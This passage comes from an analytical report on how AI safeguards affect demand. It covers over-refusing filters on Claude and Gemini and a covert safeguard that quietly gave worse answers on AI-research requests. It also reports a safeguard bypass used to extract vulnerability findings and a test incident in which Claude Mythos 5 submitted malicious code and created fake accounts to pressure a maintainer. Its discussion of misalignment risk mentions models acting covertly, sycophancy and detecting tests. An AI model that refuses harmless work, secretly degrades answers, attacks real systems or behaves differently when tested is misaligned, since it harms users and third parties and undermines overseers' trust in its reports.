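The July change went in the opposite direction because of government pressure. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In tests, the company found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a stricter filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more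 than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. For those 18 days, Anthropic's sales were at risk because officials considered a safeguard too weak.

The filters also reduce the quality of work unrelated to their purpose. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites a benchmark of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, none of them about cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could produce a gap this large, but only rarely. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity filter intervened.

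The performance loss seems to have shrunk since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a different test of scientific work.

Users don't always recognise a filter as the cause of a worse answer. When Fable 5 returned in July, many complained that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model hadn't changed but that the filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. People who leave for this reason would probably say the model had got worse, so a survey of former customers could underestimate how many left because of a safeguard.

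### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

The angriest criticism in June was about a different Fable 5 safeguard, which users couldn't see. When the system detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it was designed to give a less useful answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

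Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

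The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The policy affected only about 300 in every million requests, but anyone who got a poor answer about AI research could wonder whether Claude had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. When a block is visible, users at least know to look elsewhere.

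Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred vague answers to open refusals, but the reaction to Fable suggests that a hidden safeguard avoids complaints only until users discover it. The critics were mostly AI specialists whose own work the policy affected, and the wider public may not have noticed. There is no public count of how many of the critics cancelled.

### Other complaints about Claude

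Some complaints that summer were about refusals by the model itself, not by a filter. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes asking Claude for help with a story in which aliens produce lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. When Grush sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude wrote the story. This fits the evidence that chance can decide whether a model refuses a borderline request. Grush found the inconsistency more annoying than the refusal.

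Grush suspects that Anthropic made its models stricter to satisfy the government, but the only evidence for this is the timing. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 voters found Claude far too preachy and 39% reported no problems. People who click on an article about Claude getting worse are more likely than others to be unhappy with it, so the poll is weak evidence about Claude's users in general. Before writing the article, Grush had already been considering a move to Gemini because it was better value.

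Users can mistake other restrictions for safety measures too. The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) collects complaints from Hacker News, including one about Claude blocking the conversion of a poetry book to text. Another commenter explained that a copyright filter was responsible and probably didn't account for the book entering the public domain in January. Counting this as a complaint about excessive caution would exaggerate how much safety measures hurt Anthropic.

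### Gemini's stricter filters and lower rating

In late August 2026, users of the Gemini app began to report that it refused harmless requests. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) links the change to an update released around 26 August. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users complained that the app blocked fiction involving blood or injury, and one reported that it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

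The same article reports that Gemini's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. It credits the figures to MWM, a site that tracks apps, and Google doesn't appear to have confirmed them. The article omits the number of reviews and the period they cover, both of which matter a great deal.

The figure is more likely to be an average of recent reviews, as the article seems to describe it, than of all the ratings the app has ever received. For a simple all-time average to fall that far, the app would need 28 new one-star ratings for every 100 existing ratings, and the article appeared less than two weeks after the update. An average of recent reviews would fall by the same amount if about 22% of reviewers gave one star instead of the usual 4.66. That would still be a lot of angry reviewers, but few users of any app write reviews, and unhappy users have more reason to.

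Filters may not explain the whole drop. The update apparently changed the model too, so some reviewers may have disliked its answers. Others reported that a single blocked message could delete an entire conversation, and someone who loses hours of work would be angry whatever the reason. In early September, Gemini users on Hacker News also complained about too many AI buttons on one screen and wrong instructions for Google's own products.

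The filters may also have changed on a different date from the app update. Developers reported similar blocks in AI Studio, Google's separate website for testing its models, even with the adjustable safety settings turned off. This suggests that Google changed at least some filters on its own servers, which it could have done before or after the app update. An analyst would need a sample of the reviews, sorted by complaint and by day, to estimate how much of the drop the filters caused.

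Stricter filters may not have made Gemini safer either. One user ran 26 tests and argued that the filters blocked harmless creative writing but let through explicit images. The tests were far from a formal audit, but if the user is right, Google could reduce both kinds of error by improving the filter.

A lower rating also doesn't show that people left. Many of the reviewers presumably kept using Gemini, and some may have written a review because they wanted to stay and get the old version back, as many of GPT-4o's supporters did.

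### What business customers ask for

Business customers could react to safeguards quite differently from consumers. The person who chooses the supplier often isn't the one who uses the product, and legal and security staff may have a veto. Businesses may also differ from one another. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may want strict filters because an offensive reply would embarrass it, while a security firm may find the same filters useless or even a hindrance.

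The available evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which is selling the product. Anthropic's June announcement featured many customers' results on speed and accuracy. The payments company Stripe, for instance, reported that Fable 5 had updated a huge codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what it thinks will persuade buyers, and only indirectly what buyers care about.

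Later releases support the same conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a more intelligent model is no longer enough and that companies must also respond to customers' concerns. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75%. With Fable 5.2, it cut the basic price by a fifth. Both releases also promised fewer false alarms, which suggests that Anthropic thought strict filters put customers off.

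False alarms can be especially disruptive for businesses that use Claude to run long tasks without supervision. A person in a chat can rephrase a blocked question, but an automated task may carry on with a weaker model or fail. Developers who build their own products on Claude have to set up the switch to another model themselves.

The clearest objection from businesses was to Anthropic's rule that it must keep their traffic for 30 days. The rule helps Anthropic's staff detect attacks that spread over many requests, but a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company would store their information. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the technology advisory firm Forrester treats the rule as a risk for buyers to assess. It notes that consumer subscriptions already involved keeping data, so the change particularly affected businesses.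 The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Faces Legal, Security and Access Pushback* that the rule also prompted legal and compliance reviews.

Anthropic gave way on part of this in September. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came with an option for businesses to have none of their data kept. The company is also developing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety checks there. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the storage or the new checks. Anthropic therefore monitors some businesses less closely for now, apparently because it didn't want to lose them.

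Like the consumers in Zou's experiment, these businesses wanted to keep their information from outsiders. A buyer who lists "safety" or "security" as a reason for choosing a supplier may mean protecting data rather than preventing misuse. A useful survey of buyers would ask about the two separately, along with price and the product's capabilities. Neither an AI company nor one of its investors should run it.

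### Why revenue growth doesn't settle the question

Complaints about Fable coincided with rapid growth at Anthropic. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Strict filters evidently didn't prevent this growth, but they may have slowed it or helped it.

Most of the increase came before Fable's filters could have had much effect. Fortune's growth rates of about 144% for the second quarter and 47% for the third imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so about two-thirds of the year's increase had come by the end of June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Earlier Claude models also had filters, but narrower ones.

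Growth then slowed in the first full quarter with Fable on sale, but it would be just as wrong to blame the filters. Few companies more than double their revenue two quarters in a row, and rivals were releasing new models too. Anthropic also recommends its Opus models for most everyday work, so much of the revenue may have come from customers who never used Fable.

A more basic problem is that the most capable models get the strictest filters. Anthropic added Fable's safeguards because the model was good enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous, and customers bought it because it was good at coding and research. Strictly filtered models would therefore sell well even if every customer disliked the filters.

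Anthropic could get a better estimate by applying difference in differences to its own records. The August update removed most of the biology blocks but left the cybersecurity filter alone, so it should have made a large difference to hospitals and very little to banks. Suppose hospitals' use of Fable rose by 30% over the following three weeks and banks' use rose by 20%. If the two groups had been growing at the same rate before the update, the extra ten percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of how much the old biology filter had reduced hospitals' use. The comparison could run for only about three weeks, because Fable 5.1 changed both filters on 1 September.

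## Demand for Grok and other less-restricted models

Users who dislike the filters on Claude or Gemini can turn to a product that refuses less. The best known is Grok. Its use reached a record in January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images of real people, and fell in the spring. Open-weight models also attract people who want role-play, some of it sexual. No published study tracks whether people switch to a less-restricted product after a refusal, so usage of those products is the only basis for estimating how many do.

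### What drew people to Grok

Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and promised that it would answer "spicy" questions that most other assistants reject. In July 2025, xAI added companions to Grok, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani, and in August it added an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content.

Grok's first big jump in downloads came before these features. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the app passed one million App Store downloads within six days, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025). On one of those days, it narrowly beat ChatGPT. Grok 3 was a much better model than its predecessor, and it was free to use, while ChatGPT charged for its most advanced plan. The companions' effect is harder to isolate because xAI had released Grok 4, another major model, less than a week earlier.

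Developers seem to have chosen Grok mainly for code. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to any of several hundred models. For most of the period they studied, programming often made up more than 80% of the text that xAI's models processed there. This traffic is poor evidence that users prefer fewer refusals, because most of it was for programming and some of it was free.

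The time that heavy users spend in Grok's mobile app is better evidence of intense demand. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* reports that the most active 10% of American users spent nearly two hours a day in the app in early 2026, about twice as long as in spring 2025. This is consistent with heavy use of companion chat, but Apptopia doesn't break down the time by feature. The app's audience was 82% male, compared with 50% for ChatGPT.

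Grok earned about $79 million on mobile in its first 12 months of charging, almost exactly what ChatGPT earned in its own first 12 months, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*. It is unknown how many subscribers paid for sexual content and how many paid for a capable model.

### The image scandal of January 2026

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok's public account posted the results. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Sherwood News reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

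Authorities in Europe and India announced investigations, and the UK's prime minister promised action. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. X then limited its image tool to paying users but left Grok's separate app and website largely unchanged. Meanwhile, the Grok app, which ranked 44th in Apple's App Store on the day after Christmas, had climbed to fourth.

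The table below combines estimates from several firms. Aigazine and Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) report Similarweb's figures, and Social Media Today reports AppMagic's. The last row comes from a filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

| | December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
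|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users (Apptopia) | 12% | 15.2% | – | – |
| Monthly app users (Similarweb) | 47 million | 60 million | – | – |
| Daily app users (Similarweb) | – | – | 13.9 million | 12.2 million |
| Monthly downloads (AppMagic) | – | over 20 million | – | 8.3 million |
| Monthly users of Grok features (SpaceX) | 89 million | – | 117 million | – |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Similarweb, for example, put January's downloads at about 16 million, well below AppMagic's estimate.

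Grok gained users during the scandal, but it was already growing fast. Fortune reported that its share of daily American users was 1.6% in January 2025, so about three-quarters of the year's increase came before the scandal. January 2026 was also its fourth month of growth in a row. Some new users wanted to make sexual images, while others may have come because Grok was in the news every day.

There is little sign of a boycott large enough to offset these gains. X's daily use in the United States reached a two-year high in the first quarter of 2026, according to Apptopia. The share of its users who left each quarter rose to 20%, but it had been rising since early 2024. Many people may have left in disgust without reducing total use, because more people joined.

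Downloads then fell by nearly 60% between January and April. Social Media Today links the fall to the limits on free users. That is plausible, because someone who wanted a free way to undress people in photographs had less reason to install the app. But news coverage was also fading, and Claude was attracting unusually many new users in those months.

The later fall in use is even harder to blame on the restrictions. X limited the image tool in January, yet SpaceX counted 31% more users at the end of March than at the end of December. Grok's daily American users then fell by 28.2% between April and the early summer, according to Apptopia, and most of those who left were casual users. Use of other assistants fell too. Apptopia later reported that Microsoft's Copilot lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July.

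Apptopia's figures exaggerate the decline in Grok's share of American users. That share fell from 15.2% in January to 8.7% in June, but Apptopia added Meta AI to its comparison in between, which lowered every other app's share. Meta AI had about 15% of daily users in June, so without it Grok's share would have been about 10.2% (8.7 ÷ 0.85).

International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Grok's growth had largely stalled by December. By April, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had all overtaken Grok in daily app users worldwide. Claude and Gemini refuse more requests than Grok, so refusing less wasn't enough to keep Grok ahead.

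### The EU ban on nudification

Public anger over Grok helped produce a new law. In May 2026, European lawmakers and governments agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

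The EU ban on "nudification" apps also applies to general-purpose products such as Grok. It covers companies that sell a system in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent nudification, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). In effect, a company can no longer legally attract European users by leaving out this safeguard.

Market pressure was unlikely to produce this safeguard because the people in the images don't choose the product and can only complain, sue or ask for a law.

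The ban's effect will depend on enforcement. A day after it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but if the sites stay up while the large companies comply, users may move to them, much as searches moved to a pornography site that ignored American age-check laws.

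### Counting uncensored open-weight models

Some people alter open-weight models so that they refuse less, then publish them under labels such as "uncensored". For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, so counting every copy as a new model would more than triple the total.

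These numbers measure supply, which can grow even if demand doesn't. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025. A new tool then automated much of the work, and output rose to about 338 a month. Most producers released only one model.

The number of applications is a better clue to demand, because a developer who builds one expects somebody to use it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Developers were adding about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. General chatbots made up 37% of the total and cybersecurity tools 16%. The researchers classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud. Most of the applications seem to have small audiences. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the applications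 had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

Download figures suggest a much larger audience. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which works out to about 179 million in total. They also averaged seven likes each, or fewer than one for every 2,000 downloads.

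Download counts overstate the number of users because one user can download many times. A hobbyist who tries three models in two sizes on two computers accounts for 12 downloads, and a server that fetches a fresh copy every night accounts for 365 a year. Many people also download a model, find that it is slow or gives poor answers, and never open it again.

The number of people behind the 179 million downloads depends on how many downloads the average user accounts for. If the average is five, the downloads represent about 36 million people. If it is 50, they represent about 3.6 million, or about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users. Both averages are hypothetical, and both results include everyone who ever downloaded a model, not just current users.

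Downloads are also concentrated in the most popular models, which the average per model doesn't show. The tenth most downloaded model, StarChat-β, had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten had at least 14% of the total. StarChat-β is a programming assistant, so many of the people who downloaded it probably wanted help with code rather than a model without limits.

Downloads can also miss users, because one copy can run a chatbot that serves thousands of people. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 110 mention the messaging app Telegram, where users don't have to install a model. So neither downloads nor applications give a reliable count of users.

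### Role-play and adult use

OpenRouter's records are more useful because they show how people use the models they choose. Open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025, and about 52% of that traffic was role-play. Most of these models had not been altered to refuse less. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play partly because they often have weaker content filters.

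Much of this role-play isn't sexual. Nearly 60% of role-play text across open-weight and proprietary models fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the adult share is the same for open-weight models alone, about 8% of their traffic is adult role-play (0.52 × 0.154). The true share may be higher, because the software that sorted the requests read only the first 1,000 characters of each, and a story can become sexual later.

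Filters may not be the main reason people choose open-weight models either. Role-play uses a lot of text and earns the user no money, so price matters, and open-weight models are usually cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read the conversations, so they couldn't check whether users had tried a stricter model first. Several of the researchers worked for OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many different models.

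OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and this exaggerates the number of people who role-play. To continue a conversation, an application typically sends the model everything written so far. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, the total for a conversation of n exchanges is

total tokens = 300 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A conversation of ten exchanges uses 16,500 tokens, while one of 100 exchanges uses about 1.5 million, or about 92 times as many. A small number of people with long-running stories can therefore produce a large share of the traffic.

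Proprietary models' share of role-play traffic on OpenRouter fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. This is the best evidence that open-weight models are taking a particular kind of use from stricter ones. However, these figures are shares, so the amount of role-play on proprietary models may not have fallen. Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, where customers only have to pick another model from a list.

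### Popular models that restrict more

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a model that spread widely despite refusing often. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, which Pan and Xu treat as another possible sign of censorship.

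Yet DeepSeek was the most used family of open-weight models on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, with more than two and a half times the traffic of the runner-up, Alibaba's Qwen. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of its use. People who use it for these purposes rarely ask about imprisoned dissidents, so they may never notice that DeepSeek refuses such questions.

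Pan and Xu chose many of their questions because the Chinese government had censored the subject, so an ordinary user would be refused far less than 36% of the time. Users in China who notice refusals also have few alternatives, since the government blocks ChatGPT and regulates domestic models. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a model can refuse many questions on one subject and still attract people who use it for other things, not that people accept refusals in general.

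Moonshot, another Chinese company, limited its model's abilities rather than the requests it would accept. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro still led open-weight models on an index of overall capability in early December.

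Few customers would notice this safeguard. Kimi's predecessor scored only 33% on the same test, so the new model was far better at hacking even after the cut. A model can also lead an index without having the most users. But the example suggests that a company can limit a dangerous skill and remain competitive, at least when the cut is narrow and the model improves in other ways. A copy altered to refuse less would presumably still lack some hacking knowledge.

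### A niche or a threat

Grok's share of users depends heavily on the measure. Like DeepSeek, it had less than 5% of assistant users worldwide at the end of May 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in The American Bazaar. It had 8.7% of daily users of American chatbot apps in June, but in Zou's survey that month only 1.8% of American users used it as their main assistant. The gap may exist because many people who open Grok do most of their work with another assistant.

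According to Apptopia's data, a growing share of Grok's users also use ChatGPT or Claude, and those who downloaded either app went on to spend more time in Grok. Their interest in AI may simply have been growing, but they don't seem to have been replacing one product with the other.

Using several chatbot apps regularly is still unusual. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American chatbot-app users opened only one app at least five times in a month, and 11% opened two that often. So many of Grok's regular users probably have no other assistant on their phones, though they may use one in a browser or at work. These figures can't show whether those users left ChatGPT for Grok or never used ChatGPT.

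Services that offer many models make it even easier to use both strict and permissive ones. Venice.ai sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside others it advertises as uncensored, so one customer can use Claude for code and an uncensored model for erotica. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes how developers on OpenRouter can set one model as a fallback for another.

Less-restricted models are serious competitors in the market for companion and role-play products. Users of these products spend long hours in conversation, some pay for it, and a filter can block what they came for. Even in this market, it is uncertain how many users have switched, because nobody has measured which rivals gained users from Character.AI.

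Among general assistants, demand for less-restricted models looks niche. ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of visits to six leading chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), and the products that gained the most ground on it over the year included Gemini and Claude, which both have strict filters. A leading company could lose most of its erotic role-play to less-restricted models with little change in its user numbers.

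Less-restricted models can do a lot of harm even if their market is small. Grok produced millions of images in nine days, and one person with a fraud tool can defraud many people.

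## Whether competition rewards spending on alignment

Competition probably rewards the parts of alignment that customers notice, such as following instructions accurately and rarely refusing harmless requests. It gives companies much less reason to prevent rare or hidden misbehaviour, because customers can't tell which companies have done so. This conclusion is based more on economic theory than on sales data, since nobody can compare the sales of well-aligned and badly aligned models without a reliable way to tell them apart.

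### When cutting safety pays

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

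A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When μ and e both equal 1 and neither of two firms knows how capable it is, each firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its level of safety. If one firm alone cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%.

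| Safety level of both firms | Payoff for each firm | Payoff for a firm that alone cuts safety by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If both firms start at complete safety, each can gain an advantage by cutting safety to move faster. But if both do so, neither gains an advantage and the AI is more dangerous. They stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the added speed. At that level, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each firm's payoff is half of what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

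The general formula for the level at which teams stop cutting is

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and s can't exceed 1. With five firms instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two firms and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two firms in the example learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a firm that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

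Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply similar reasoning to AI companies. Careful development costs money for testing and research, delays releases, and sometimes means giving up a profitable product. A company may never recover these costs. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize safety failures. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. They also acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, which gives companies less reason to hurry.

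AI companies don't always behave as the race model predicts. After a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). They may have done so because they feared an accident, not because customers wanted it. There also seem to be limits to what a company will do alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company won't slow down developing its most powerful models unless the whole industry does.

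### When alignment makes a product better

A model that does what its users intend is more useful, so spending on alignment can help a company compete. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that safety only slows a company down. In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. A company that had skipped this training to save time would have had a worse product.

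A small change to the race model shows how much this matters. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of by 1. The formula becomes

s = μ ÷ (k × e × n)

If alignment work recovers half its cost by making the product more useful, k is 0.5, and the two firms in the example choose complete safety. If it recovers the whole cost, k is zero and no firm has a reason to cut alignment work.

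Much of the disagreement about competition is therefore about the size of k, which differs between kinds of alignment work. Teaching a model to follow instructions probably pays for itself. Checking whether it would deceive its developers in rare circumstances takes money and time, and customers see no difference if the check finds no deception.

Business customers may reward more alignment work than consumers do. They increasingly give models access to their code, files and email for hours at a time, so a model that deletes files or fakes a test result costs them money. They are likely to notice some of these failures and can move to another supplier. Askell and colleagues add that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a reputation to protect.

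Trust in a company's values could also attract buyers, but a public commitment to safety carries risks too. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan reports that the company also warns that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus lists a wide range of possible problems, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic has lost customers for these reasons.

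Customers can also reward misaligned behaviour. They liked sycophantic replies and often mistook them for honest ones, so a company that trains its model to please customers may make it less aligned.

### Why buyers can't reward what they can't observe

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Only bad cars remain on the market, and the price falls to $4,000 or less, even though buyers would have paid up to $10,000 for a car they knew was good.

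Competition can fail to reward spending on alignment when customers can't tell whether they're getting it. Suppose that making a model reliably honest costs $2 per customer per month, and that customers would pay $5 for it if they could verify it. A rival can make the same promise without spending anything. If customers can't tell the difference, they pay both companies the same, and the honest model's developer earns $2 less per customer. Neither company then has a commercial reason to make its model reliably honest, even though customers value that at more than twice what it costs.

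In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the institute, a research group, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Customers have almost no way to check whether she is right.

Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI developers are partly guessing about what they are selling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One step in the argument is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or might realise more often that they are being tested.

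METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

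The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, and examples in it that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But their review was fairly light and based only on that document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. More access might have resolved some of their doubts. Even so, they had far more information than a customer choosing between two chatbots.

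METR later got more access to study a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

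Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, because information about capabilities does increase the danger in the race model. The redaction also means that the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

### Whether the Mythos 5 incident reduced demand

Customers can react to misconduct once it becomes public. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its detailed account in October, the institute reported that no harm had resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it did not attack less often.

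Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. A customer deciding whether to trust the newer models would need to know which explanation is correct.

It is unclear whether the incident cost Anthropic any customers. The company's growth slowed in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the October account appeared. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's, along with its data retention rules. The fourth quarter will be no easier to interpret, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and cut its price in November.

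The news also came out gradually. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September and mentioned that the institute had already reported the Mythos incident. Comparing sales just before and after the October account would therefore miss any customers who had left earlier.

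Daily data from a service such as OpenRouter would be more useful than quarterly revenue. An analyst could check whether Claude's share of programming traffic fell after each disclosure, relative to its share of traffic for tasks where a rogue model could do little damage. Prediction markets might also help. Mowshowitz inferred from them that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. Price movements after each disclosure would show whether traders expected the disclosure to hurt the company, though traders may worry more about lawsuits than about lost customers.

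Customers might care about misconduct even if demand didn't change. They have reason to leave Claude only if they believe a rival's model behaves better, and news about one company is poor evidence about the others. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like the four it had disclosed. A company that searches this thoroughly and publishes the results can look worse than one that never searched, which gives companies a commercial reason not to search.

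### A strict firm and a permissive one

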